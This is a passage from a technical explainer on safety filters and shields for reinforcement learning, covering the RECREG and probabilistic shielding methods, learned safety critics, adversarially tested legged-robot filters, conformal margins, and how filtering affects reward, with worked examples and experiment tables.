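At step t, RECREG takes the task policy's action only if the probability of ever failing, with the fallback in control from the next step on, is below εₜ. Otherwise it takes the fallback's action. Recovery RL uses a similar switch, but its critic measures the safety of the mixture of the two policies, whereas RECREG's critic measures the safety of the fallback.

For a run of T steps, the simplest choice is a budget of ε/T per step. For an endless run, the budget at step t can be εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which adds up to exactly ε over all steps. With ε at 5%, the first step gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the hundredth 0.0003%.

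#### The constraint theorem

The theorem states that the machine fails with probability at most ε under any task policy if the fallback's own risk from the start is below ε and the budgets add up to at most ε. The proof assigns each failure to the last task action before it. If that action came at step t, only the fallback acted between then and the failure. The monitor had already checked that the risk of taking that action and then following the fallback was below εₜ. Summed over all steps, the probability of failure is therefore at most ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …, which is at most ε.

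However, this sum leaves out failures that occur before the task policy has acted. The published proof treats that case as an alternative to the others, but both can add to the total. Suppose ε is 5% and the fallback has to get the machine out of a starting position that carries a 4% risk. If the machine survives, the task policy can then take a risk of just under 5%, which brings the total to about 8.8%. A valid bound is the starting risk plus the sum of the budgets, which can approach 2ε. A designer can restore the limit of ε by counting both against it, for example 1% for the start and 4% for the budgets. If the fallback carries no risk from the starting position, the original statement holds.

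#### Spending the budget less cautiously

Fixed budgets leave much of the permitted risk unused. With the shrinking budgets above, the robot is allowed to cross the icy ramp only at the first step, even though five crossings would carry a total risk of just 4.9%.

In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli therefore keep a running budget that starts at ε. At each step, they subtract only the risk of failing at that step, then rescale the remainder because the machine survived. This rule permits all five crossings.

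The theorem does not cover the running budget, because the budget's limits at successive steps can add up to far more than ε. The total risk can also exceed the budget. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a bad corridor, where the fallback has a 9.8% risk, or to a safe one, where it has none. The average is 4.9%, so the monitor allows the action. The step carries no immediate risk, so the budget stays at 5%. In the bad corridor, the fallback takes over, with its 9.8% risk. In the safe one, the task policy can still cross the icy ramp five times, with a combined risk of 4.9%. The total risk is the average of the two, or 7.35%.

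### Rules with a memory, and failures far in the future

Like the water-tank shield, RECREG can enforce rules that depend on the past. In one test on *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This rule depends on the past because a single screen does not show how many steps have passed since the pickup.

RECREG represents the rule as an *automaton*, a machine that moves between a finite number of states as events occur. For this rule, it counts the steps since the pick-up and enters a "violated" state if too many pass. The algorithm then pairs each game state s with the automaton's state q, written (s, q). The rule about history becomes an ordinary failure set, made up of every pair in which q is the violated state. Pairing the states makes the problem larger. In one of the grid worlds, a 22-state automaton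 turns 225 locations into 4,950 pairs.

The fallback learns to minimise the probability of ever reaching such a pair. Ordinary discounting would make distant failures look unlikely, as in the example of the ship and the reef. RECREG uses *eventual discounting* instead, which applies the discount factor only after a failure. The machine then stays in the failed state and pays a cost of 1 at every step, which adds up to

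1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a failure has a cost of 100 whether it happens now or in 300 steps. The expected cost is therefore 100 times the probability of failing, so the policy that minimises one also minimises the other. Since nothing is discounted before a failure, there can again be several solutions, as with the parked car. The convergence proof assumes that all scores start at zero.

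The task policy learns separately. When the monitor rejects one of its actions, the algorithm gives that action a value of zero, so the policy learns to propose something else. This requires rewards that are never negative, because if every permitted action led to a penalty, the rejected actions would have the highest value.

### Exact, model-based and model-free checks

The theorem assumes that the monitor knows the risk of each action. RECREG has three ways to obtain it.

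In exact mode, the designer supplies all the transition probabilities, and the algorithm computes the risks before training begins. The guarantee then applies from the first step.

In model-based mode, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happened after each action, then uses them to compute the risk over the next H steps. The calculation assumes that any excessive risk shows up within H steps, as it does for a car that has passed its last chance to brake. The monitor subtracts a margin ε′ from the budget to allow for errors in the estimates.

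The guarantee in this mode requires a number of visits to every combination of state and action that grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² × number of states

times a logarithmic factor. In one 400-state grid world, H is 4 and ε′ is 0.0005, so the formula gives about 26 billion visits even before that factor. The combinations include the unsafe actions, so a machine that gathered the data itself would fail many times before the guarantee applied. The monitor's confidence also leaks. If each check has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, 400 checks can add 4 percentage points to the probability that the guarantee fails.

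In model-free mode, the algorithm learns the risks directly from experience, without estimating transition probabilities. The proof shows that the monitor eventually stops making mistakes if the machine keeps trying every action in every state, but the proof does not bound how long this takes.

The modes also differ in speed. In a small version of *Pacman* with 8,124 states, the exact and model-free modes ran at about 2,600 steps per second. The model-based mode ran at 250 steps per second with exact calculation and 27 when it estimated each risk from 10,000 simulated runs, which would be too slow for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second.

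### What the experiments found

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on small simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the media task, the agent must keep a data buffer from emptying, and in the bridge task, it must cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. The colour-bomb task has the 22-state automaton, and in Mini Pacman the agent must avoid a ghost. The table shows the share of runs without a violation at the end of training. The baseline is plain Q-learning, a standard algorithm with no filter.

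| Task | Required | Exact | Model-based | Model-free | No filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 36.8% |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 0% |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 89.4% | 39.6% |

Exact mode missed the safety target only in media streaming, by about one standard error. The model-free mode missed it by almost ten percentage points in Mini Pacman, which has the most states to learn about. The model-based mode came much closer to the target there but earned a return of only 0.063, compared with 0.995 for exact mode. Three constrained-training algorithms also met or nearly met the safety target on the bridge, but none ever reached the other side.

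For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings from images and trains policies inside that model. Before each action, the monitor simulates 512 possible futures of 30 or 50 steps and hands control to the fallback if more than 1% of them contain a violation.

This reduced the violation rate for the 30-step rule in *Seaquest* by 86% compared with DreamerV3 alone, and the average score rose from 2,440 to 2,700. A second rule forbade being hit or running out of oxygen, among other things, so following it is close to playing well anyway. The violation rate for that rule fell by only 16%, while the score rose to 3,140. In three robot-navigation tasks, violations fell by about 89% to 96%, but the robots also got less done. In the hardest task, the return dropped from 20.6 to 7.9. An earlier shield by the same authors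 did about as well on navigation.

The theorem does not cover these larger tests. They use a fixed risk limit of 1% per step in runs of 1,000 steps or, in *Seaquest*, up to 27,000. The limits for a full run therefore add up to at least 10, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, that sum does not bound the chance of a violation during the run. Even with a perfect model, a fixed limit per step lets risk accumulate.

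### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

The running budget leaked because it gave the same allowance to the good corridor and the bad one. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this by making the allowance part of the state. Each state s is paired with a *safety level* q, the highest probability of failure still permitted from there. The run starts with q equal to the overall limit p.

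The method first computes β(s), an upper bound on the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s. At each step, the task policy chooses an action and also a safety level q(s′) for every state s′ that might follow. The shield imposes two conditions:

- the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must average at most q;
- no new level may be lower than β(s′).

In the corridor example, the bad corridor needs a level of at least 9.8%. Since the average may not exceed 5%, the safe corridor can have a level of at most 0.2%, which rules out even one crossing of the ramp. The total risk stays within 5%.

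The safety proof is again by induction, on the number of steps. From a state outside the failure set, the probability of failing within zero steps is 0, which is at most the state's level. Suppose that from each state, the probability of failing within n steps is at most that state's level. Then the probability of failing within n + 1 steps from the current state is at most the average of the next levels, which the first condition keeps at or below q. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever failing from the start is at most p.

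Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, with exact values of β, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as any policy that respects the limit. This is consistent with the coin-toss result because here the policy assigns a level to each outcome before the toss. It can assign 100% to heads and 0% to tails, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. The method has no separate fallback policy. When the level has fallen to β(s), only the safest actions remain available.

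This guarantee requires the designer to know the *safety dynamics*, the transition probabilities that affect failure. These can be much simpler than the full dynamics. In the largest test, a version of *Pacman*, the shield needed the movements of Pacman and the ghost but not the positions of the coins. This still left more than 100,000 states.

The team trained PPO, a standard algorithm, inside the shield on tasks that included grid worlds and *Pacman*. PPO stayed within the risk limit throughout training and earned more reward on every task than two constrained-training algorithms, which learned to stay within the limit but not to do the task well. When the team relaxed the limit to 50%, one of these two also found a good policy on the two simplest tasks, but much more slowly than PPO.

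Choosing a safety level for every possible next state makes learning harder. In the later comparison by Goodall and Belardinelli, both methods were given the exact dynamics, and RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on the colour-bomb task. The shield with the optimality proof did worse because the proof concerns the best policy that exists, which training may not find.

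Other recent shields do not need a known model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate whether a whole multi-step manoeuvre will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checks single steps, and task performance was similar.

*ProSh* (2025) guarantees that the policy exceeds its safety limit by at most γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's error and γ is the discount factor for safety costs. This bound falls to zero as the critic becomes exact, but with γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.001 allows an excess of 0.099, about twice a 5% limit.

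## What changes when the safety value is learned

A *safety critic* is a safety value function learned from data, usually as a neural network. Its estimates always contain some error. If the critic overestimates safety, the monitor may switch to the fallback too late for it to help. If it underestimates safety, the monitor takes control from the task policy unnecessarily.

When the braking car is travelling at 10 m/s, overestimating its margin by just over 1 m can cause a crash, as misjudging the stopping distance did in the earlier example. If the critic instead underestimates the margin, the car stops sooner than it needs to. For example, if the critic gives a negative margin at 14 m from the wall, where the true margin is 4 m, the fallback is triggered at 19 m and the car stops 9 m from the wall.

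*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) measured both errors on a simulated robot car that must avoid obstacles while a disturbance pushes it. The car has only five state variables, so a grid of 91 million values could still provide a reference solution. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. The fallback, also a neural network, failed from 10.4% of the states in which the best possible policy would have stayed safe.

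When the monitor checked only whether the critic's value was positive, 94% of the test runs stayed safe. Every run began in a state from which the learned fallback, acting alone, could avoid failure, so in the other 6% the monitor let the task policy reach a state from which the fallback could not recover.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Training that minimises average error can select a critic that causes a crash over one that leads to the right decision at every distance. For example, two critics might estimate the safety margin for the car at 10 m/s, at distances from 0 to 100 m. The first is exact except between 8 and 10 m, where it overestimates the margin by 2 m. Its average error is 4 cm, but it rates the step to 9 m as safe and the car crashes. The second halves every margin above 20 m and is otherwise exact. Its average error is about 19 m, but its decisions are all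 correct because half of a positive margin is still positive.

The critic also has the least data on the states where its accuracy matters most. A car in normal use is almost never moving at 10 m/s when it is 9 m from a wall, and a filter that works well prevents it from ever reaching that state.

The task policy can make the critic's errors more harmful by learning to exploit them. Suppose a course has 50 shortcuts that save time but sometimes end in a crash, and the critic wrongly approves each with a probability of 1.4%, independently of the others. The chance that it approves at least one is about 51%. A task policy that learns while the filter is active will try many shortcuts, earn extra reward on any that the critic approves, and learn to repeat them. The critic's error rate on randomly chosen states is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on the states that such a policy chooses.

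### Raising the threshold

The simplest fix is to require a higher estimated value before approving an action. If the critic never overestimates the margin by more than e, a monitor that requires an estimate of at least e approves only safe states. A threshold of 2 m would be enough for the critic with the 4 cm average error. But the designer has to know the largest error to set this threshold, and it cannot be determined from the average.

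Sue and colleagues, whose growing penalty for failure appeared earlier, prove that their filter is safe with a threshold of zero if Q is exact, the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is recoverable. The filter rejects any proposed action whose Q is not above zero and executes the action with the highest Q instead. Because the penalty makes zero the boundary between safe and irrecoverable states, the machine stays recoverable.

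The published proof wrongly treats the reward for entering an irrecoverable state as negative, although the machine has not failed yet and the reward is positive. The theorem still holds, because the later penalty makes the total negative.

The guarantee no longer holds when Q is learned, so Sue and colleagues raise the threshold. They tested this on a simulated car whose shortest route to the goal leads through a forbidden circle. They tried many thresholds and found that at 67.38 no run with the filter violated the constraint, whereas only 1.7% of runs were safe without a filter. They also applied the filter to four task policies it had not been trained with. Three had no violations, including one that acted at random, and the fourth was safe in 98.8% of runs.

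The filter was also tested on a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats its metal coils. The limb had to stay within 30° of vertical, but the learned simulator used to train the filter had a typical error of about 15°. With the threshold raised to 90, the limb stayed within the limit, but the filter was very conservative. The test used only one fixed sequence of movements.

Restricting the form of the filter can also restore a guarantee. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the filter solve a small quadratic program at each step, as many model-based filters do, but learn the program's parameters by reinforcement learning. This structure is easier to analyse than a general neural network, so they can certify that the filter keeps the machine persistently safe. In their numerical tests, the learned filter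 was safer and intervened less than both a model-based filter and an ordinary network.

### Simulating the fallback against an adversary

Model predictive shielding simulates the fallback policy instead of relying on a learned critic. But the outcome also depends on disturbances such as wind, slopes and pushes, and a single simulation includes only one sequence of them.

ISAACS trains the robot's control network against an opponent. The control network is trained to avoid failure, a second network is trained to choose disturbances that cause it, and a third is the critic for both. The critic learns from the discounted worst-margin equation with the disturbance as an adversary. The disturbance network updates more often than the control network so that it can adapt to the robot's current strategy. Training also keeps a leaderboard of earlier versions of the control and disturbance networks,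 because a robot trained only against the latest opponent might no longer beat earlier ones.

The resulting fallback policy withstood worst-case disturbances much better than one trained with random disturbances. A random disturbance seldom comes at the worst moment from the worst direction, and this becomes even less likely as the number of disturbance variables grows.

At run time, the monitor can simulate the proposed action followed by the fallback, with the learned opponent choosing the disturbances. If the opponent doesn't find the most damaging push, the simulation can still end safely even though the real machine could fail. The simulation wrongly predicted safety in 12% of the states where the fallback fails under the true worst-case disturbances.

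The version with a proof does not trust the learned opponent at all:

1. It simulates the proposed action and then the fallback for H steps, without disturbances. This gives a reference path.
2. It computes a feedback controller that steers the machine back towards this path after a push.
3. Around each point of the path, it computes a region that contains every state the permitted disturbances could produce.
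4. It approves the action if none of these regions touches the failure set and the controller never needs more force than the machine has.

If the check fails, the machine follows the most recently approved path. Hsu and colleagues prove that an approved path keeps it safe for at least H + 1 steps under any disturbance within the bounds. The guarantee has no time limit if the path also ends in a set of states where the machine can stay safe forever.

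| Monitor for the simulated car | Safe runs |
| --- | --- |
| Critic, threshold 0 | 94% |
| Critic, threshold 0.05 | 100% |
| Simulation against the learned opponent | 99% |
| Simulation against all permitted disturbances, H = 50 | 100% |

The critic with the higher threshold did as well as the check with a proof and intervened about as often. But someone had to find that threshold, 0.05, which is difficult before a real machine is in use. The proof also has a weakness in practice, because its regions come from a linear approximation of the car's motion. The experiment enlarged the disturbance bounds by 5% to allow for the approximation's error, so the guarantee holds only if 5% is enough.

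### Filters for legged robots

A walking robot has too many state variables for a grid, and computing every possible outcome of a disturbance would make its filter very cautious. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the simulation against a learned opponent on four-legged robots with 36 state variables. The monitor approves the task policy only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within a fixed number of steps without falling. As in Bastani's method, a shorter simulation only makes the monitor more cautious.

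In training, the opponent could push the robot's body with up to 50 newtons of force. The team then tugged a real robot as if with a rope while it walked, and in a separate test sent it over irregular ground that the training had not included. The comparison filter used the critic from the same training.

| Test on the real robot | No filter | Critic | Simulated game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs without a fall, tugging | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
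| Tugs withstood | 6 of 16 | 22 of 28 | 53 of 56 |
| Lowest peak force in a failed run | 41.4 N | 40.0 N | 52.7 N |
| Runs without a fall, irregular ground | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With the simulated game, the robot fell only after tugs stronger than those in training, while with the critic it fell at 40 N. The samples are small, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that they could not repeat exactly the same tugs for each filter. On a second robot, the filter kept 8 of 10 runs safe, compared with 7 of 10 for the manufacturer's walking controller, although the filtered robot withstood stronger tugs.

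In the hardest test, which was run in simulation, the team trained a new opponent to defeat each filter, then played 1,000 games for each. The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 3% of games against the opponent trained to defeat it, compared with 84% to 89% under random disturbances. The critic filter kept the robot safe in 10% of games against that same opponent, so the gameplay filter's advantage on the real robot did not carry over.

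The robot may have been bound to fall from some starting states, but the fallback alone survived 17% of the games against this opponent, so in roughly 14% of them the robot fell because the monitor had let the task policy act. Random testing would have missed almost all of this weakness. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the filter should not be the only safeguard in a system where a catastrophic failure is unacceptable.

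Part of the problem is that adversarial training may never converge. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that its version converges locally, meaning that it will approach a suitable solution if it starts near one. A very different opponent might still do better than the trained one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the method to train a fallback, an opponent and a critic for a contest between robots with 62 observed variables.

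The condition that ends the simulation also matters. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot has to jump a 25 cm gap while a trained opponent pushes it with up to 30 N. A filter that only required the robot to reach the far side often got it across, but the robot could then fall on landing. Requiring the robot to stay safe afterwards gave a significantly higher success rate.

A safety filter can prevent only the kinds of violations it checks for, even if its simulation is accurate. The filter in *Shield-Loco* (2026) simulates a robot's full physics to choose safe footholds. It greatly reduced violations, and the remaining ones happened while the legs were moving between safe footholds.

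### Testing a learned safe set by sampling

Another approach is to measure how often a learned safe set is wrong before relying on it. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) do this for DeepReach, which trains a neural network to solve the worst-margin equation. A *reachable tube* is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, and the safe set contains all other states.

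Their method draws N random states from the learned safe set, simulates the learned fallback from each, and counts the failures, k. It then looks for an upper bound ε on the unsafe share of the set that satisfies

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the unsafe share were exactly ε. β is therefore the risk that a lucky sample makes the set look safer than it is. In the earlier example of 300 runs without an intervention, k = 0, β = 5% and ε = 1%.

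Lin and Bansal applied the method to three simulated cars that must not collide, a system with nine state variables. Out of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 led to a collision, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of the set is safe. With this many samples, the bound is still about 99.97% at a much stricter β of 10⁻¹⁶, which makes it practically certain that the sample is representative.

An earlier version of the method allowed no failures in the sample, so for the three cars it shrank the safe set until no sampled failures remained in it. Accepting a safety level of 99.974% instead of 99.999% made the verified set about 45% larger.

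Lin and Bansal also retrain the network to predict the simulated outcomes, giving optimistic errors 1,000 times the weight of pessimistic ones. At a required level of 99.99%, retraining enlarged the verified set by 2.3% for the cars and 9.6% for a landing rocket. For a rocket that also had to avoid no-go zones, only the retrained network had a verifiable safe set at that level.

The percentage applies to states drawn at random from the set, but a monitor does not hand over at random states. Suppose 0.026% of a set is unsafe, all in a thin layer at the boundary that makes up 0.1% of the set. If every handover happens in that layer and the handovers are spread evenly over it, up to 26% of them could fail. Lin and Bansal's test also covers a fixed length of time and assumes the simulator is right. They leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

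### Conformal prediction

Lin and Bansal prove that their counting method is equivalent to *split conformal prediction*, a general way to put a margin of error on any model's predictions. Suppose engineers record 99 stops of the braking car and note how much the critic overestimated the margin each time. They sort these errors from smallest to largest, find that the 95th is 0.6 m, and subtract 0.6 m from every later estimate.

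If the next stop takes place under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the errors of all 100 stops. It has a 5% chance of being among the five largest, so the corrected estimate is too high at most 5% of the time. This bound holds regardless of how the critic works or how good it is, but a poor critic results in a large margin.

This *coverage* of 95% is an average over all stops. If 5% of stops happen on ice and the critic is always 2 m too optimistic there, coverage can still be 95% overall even though every estimate on ice is wrong.

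A margin that covers 95% of individual estimates can also fail much more often over a whole run. If each of 40 checks in a run has an independent 5% chance of an error larger than the margin, the chance of at least one such error is 87%. Engineers can fix this by recording whole runs and setting the margin from the largest error in each, so that it covers every check in 95% of runs. The next run may still be among the other 5%.

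Both versions require new data to resemble the recorded data. A filter can itself break this condition, because subtracting a margin changes when the fallback takes over and therefore which states the machine visits. Retraining the task policy can also change which states the machine visits.

*Adaptive conformal inference* drops the requirement by adjusting the margin during operation. For a target error rate of 5%, a typical rule lowers a working rate by 0.0095 after each error and raises it by 0.0005 after each correct estimate. A lower working rate means a wider margin. Nineteen correct estimates offset one error, so the long-run frequency of errors approaches 5% even if conditions change.

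In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use adaptive conformal inference to adjust when a learned filter switches to its fallback. If the critic's recent predictions have been poor, the filter switches earlier. The method's guarantee holds only over the long run, so it is weakest for the most serious failures, where a single error can end the run. The standard update rule also responds in the same way to an error of 1 cm and an error of 10 m.

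### Filters that work from camera images

The monitor described so far uses quantities such as distance and speed. A robot with a camera receives only images, and some failures, such as a spilled drink, are hard to express as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced a filter for this case. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a *latent*, and a *world model* predicts how the latent will change after each action. A classifier learns which latents count as failures. Reinforcement learning then computes the safety value and the fallback inside the world model, so training does not require many real spills.

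Researchers have since applied the method to more complicated machines. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) combines features from an existing image network with measurements of the humanoid robot's body. Its world model uses the last three latents and actions to predict what comes next.

This kind of filter can tell two states apart only if their latents differ. A single photograph of the wall shows the car's distance but not its speed, so a car 14 m away has the same latent at 10 m/s as at 20 m/s, although it can stop in time only at 10 m/s. A filter that uses only this latent must either block the car at both speeds or allow it at both, and training the critic further won't help. Several images in a row would show the speed.

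*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how overcautious such shared latents make a filter. It compares three designs that differ in where information about failures enters. In one, the world model itself learns to predict safety, so that its latent keeps the relevant details. Another leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate image network trained only on safety.

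The world model's predictions can also be wrong, and the critic inherits those errors because it learned from imagined runs. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent with the one computed from the next real image. It uses adaptive conformal inference to turn the recent differences into a set of plausible latents, then acts on the lowest safety value in that set, so it becomes more cautious when the world model has been predicting badly. It cannot correct a latent that leaves out the car's speed, since the predicted and observed latents could agree while both omit it. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) lists other extensions, including filters that detect unfamiliar images and barrier functions learned together with the world model.

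A robot may also use one world model both to plan its task and to check the plan. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright during a fast turn, the planner will choose the turn because it saves time, and the safety filter will approve it because it relies on the same prediction. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore argues for deciding independently which commands the robot may execute. A separate image network for safety provides some independence, but a smear on the lens of a shared camera can still mislead both networks.

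## What replacement costs in reward

A robot unloads boxes from a truck. At each step it can carry one box down the ramp, which earns 1 point, or tip a stack of 12 off the truck. Tipping earns 12 points but crushes the robot, so it earns nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, carrying boxes forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 points. The policy that earns the most is therefore to tip the stack immediately. The best safe policy earns 2 points less, so any safe method must give up at least 2 points.

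The replacement mechanism can reduce reward further than the constraint alone does. Suppose the robot has already learned to tip the stack, and engineers then add a safety filter whose fallback is to stand still. The robot proposes tipping at every step, so the filter always makes it stand still, and it receives no reward. Of the 12 points lost, the constraint accounts for 2 and the mechanism for 10.

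Experiments often report only the total loss in reward. For example, RECREG lowered the return in robot navigation, but the reported results do not show how much of that loss would also have occurred under the best safe policy.

### Learning inside the filter

Oh and colleagues prove that the mechanism's cost can vanish if the task policy learns with the filter switched on. Their theorem is about the perfect filter described earlier. Let Ω* be the largest recoverable set, and call an action safe in state s if every possible next state lies in Ω*. A perfect filter is then a function φ(s, a) with two properties for every state in Ω*:

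- φ(s, a) is always a safe action;
- if a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The definition leaves open which safe action replaces an unsafe one.

The policy then learns in a *filtered decision process*. Its states are those in Ω*, and proposing an action a has the consequences of φ(s, a):

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The filter is now part of the environment, and the learning algorithm does not need to know that it exists. The theorem assumes that every run starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the transition probabilities, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It makes three claims:

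1. The machine stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the task policy proposes.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible there, then running that policy through the same filter on the real machine is safe, and its return is within ε of the best safe policy's.

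The first claim follows from the same induction as in the earlier safety proofs. The second holds because a fixed filter simply turns one Markov decision process into another. For the third, the proof compares two Bellman equations for reward. In the filtered process, the best value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). For policies that may take only safe actions, the equation is

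V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

φ never returns an unsafe action and leaves every safe action unchanged, so the values of φ(s, a) over all actions a are exactly the safe actions. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set. Each is a contraction with a single solution, so the two solutions are equal. A policy also produces the same states and rewards in the filtered process as on the real machine with the filter on, so a shortfall of ε is the same in both.

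The table applies this to the unloading robot. Each entry is the return if the robot proposes the action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

| Proposed action | No filter | Fallback carries a box | Fallback stands still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry one box | 11.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Tip the stack | 12 | 10 | 9 |

If the fallback stands still, proposing to tip the stack wastes a step, so the robot learns to carry boxes. It earns 10 points, as much as the best safe policy, even though the fallback itself unloads nothing. If the fallback carries a box, proposing to tip the stack earns the same reward as proposing to carry a box. The robot may then keep proposing to tip the stack indefinitely, which does no harm as long as the filter is on.

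The theorem describes the limit of training but not how quickly training approaches it. The convergence proofs behind the second claim cover simple cases such as Q-learning with a table of values. Deep reinforcement learning usually has no such proof, so for a neural network the theorem shows only that a good policy exists. Experiments are needed to test whether training finds it.

### The Safety Gymnasium tests

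Oh and colleagues tested the approach on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, using a small robot with two driven wheels. In the *Goal* task, the robot drives to a fixed target past four pillars. In the *Circle* task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle. Both tasks take place inside a square wall, and hitting a pillar or crossing the wall counts as a violation.

The robot's observations have 72 variables in *Goal* and 40 in *Circle*, so the team had to train the fallback and its safety critic. The team then used them to build two filters. The value-based filter compares the critic's estimate with a threshold. The simulation-based filter works like model predictive shielding and requires the robot to nearly stop within 100 steps.

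The task policies were trained with SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard algorithm. The baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run, and CPO (constrained policy optimization), which applies constraints during training. Each method ran with five random seeds and trained for 100,000 steps in *Goal* and 150,000 in *Circle*.

The simulation-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. CPO had the most violations in *Goal*, and unfiltered SAC had the most in *Circle*.

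In *Goal*, the filtered policies matched unfiltered SAC's return. CPO's return was much lower after the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. In *Circle*, the simulation-based filter gave a clearly higher return than any other method, and the value-based filter roughly matched unfiltered SAC.

A filter cannot raise the best achievable return, so the gain in *Circle* must come from easier learning. Moving fast earns reward there but also causes crashes, and each crash ends an unfiltered run. The filter lets the robot keep practising instead. In *Goal*, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, and the filter made less difference to how fast the robot learned.

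The count of zero covers only the task policy's training. The fallback and critic had already trained in the simulator for two million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policy, and presumably crashed many times. Oh and colleagues also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying a range of settings on the same tasks. The method therefore needs a simulator good enough to produce a filter before the task policy starts to learn on a real machine.

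### Where the theorem stops applying

If the filter is safe but stricter than necessary, the same proof shows that training finds the best policy among those the filter allows. More training cannot recover the reward lost to the unnecessary restrictions. In the example from Miller and colleagues where only the task policy could return from state B, a policy trained inside a filter based on the fallback's safety would still earn no reward.

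The filter must also be a fixed function of the current state and action. A dwell time breaks this condition because the fallback keeps control for a while even if the task policy's next proposed action is safe. A critic that continues to learn during task training also breaks it, because the filtered process then changes while the policy is learning.

A policy trained without the filter may not earn a good return with it. The unloading robot lost all its reward this way. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a less artificial case, in which a robot arm's learned policy picks up a bag but spills its contents. A filter that switches at the last moment prevents the spill but also stops the robot from lifting the bag. A smoother filter, based on a control barrier function, guides the same policy to a safe grasp, and the robot completes the task. Changing the filter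 can thus be an alternative to retraining the policy.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, warn that even a smooth filter can make an otherwise stable system circle endlessly or settle in the wrong place. Optimising the controller and filter together removed these false resting points in simulated obstacle avoidance. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, also attribute poor performance to the separation between controller and filter. In their tests, in simulation and on a small Crazyflie drone, controllers trained with the filter learned to account for it and performed better.

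*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a problem with training inside the filter, called *action aliasing*. Projection maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so they earn the same reward however close each was to being safe. A plain switch makes this problem worse because it replaces every rejected proposal with the fallback's action.

For the braking car 14 m from the wall, the monitor rejects any braking weaker than about 0.91 m/s² and applies full braking instead, whether the learner chose to hold its speed, accelerate hard or brake gently. If the learner holds its speed and tries only small variations, every trial has the same outcome, and it gets no sign that slightly firmer braking would let it keep control. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that the algorithm eventually tries everything, but this may take a long time.

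### Training a policy to run without the monitor

Sometimes the monitor is available only during training, for example because it needs too much computing power to run on the finished machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* presents SAILR, an algorithm for this case. Its monitor overrules an action only if the action is riskier than the fallback's choice by more than a threshold η.

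When the monitor intervenes, the fallback steers the machine to safety, but the learning algorithm's data for that run stop at the rejected proposal, with a penalty and no further reward. With a penalty of 1, proposing to tip the stack is worth −1 to the unloading robot, while carrying boxes is still worth 10. The two options are no longer tied, and a robot that has learned the difference can work without the monitor.

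#### When a penalty is not enough

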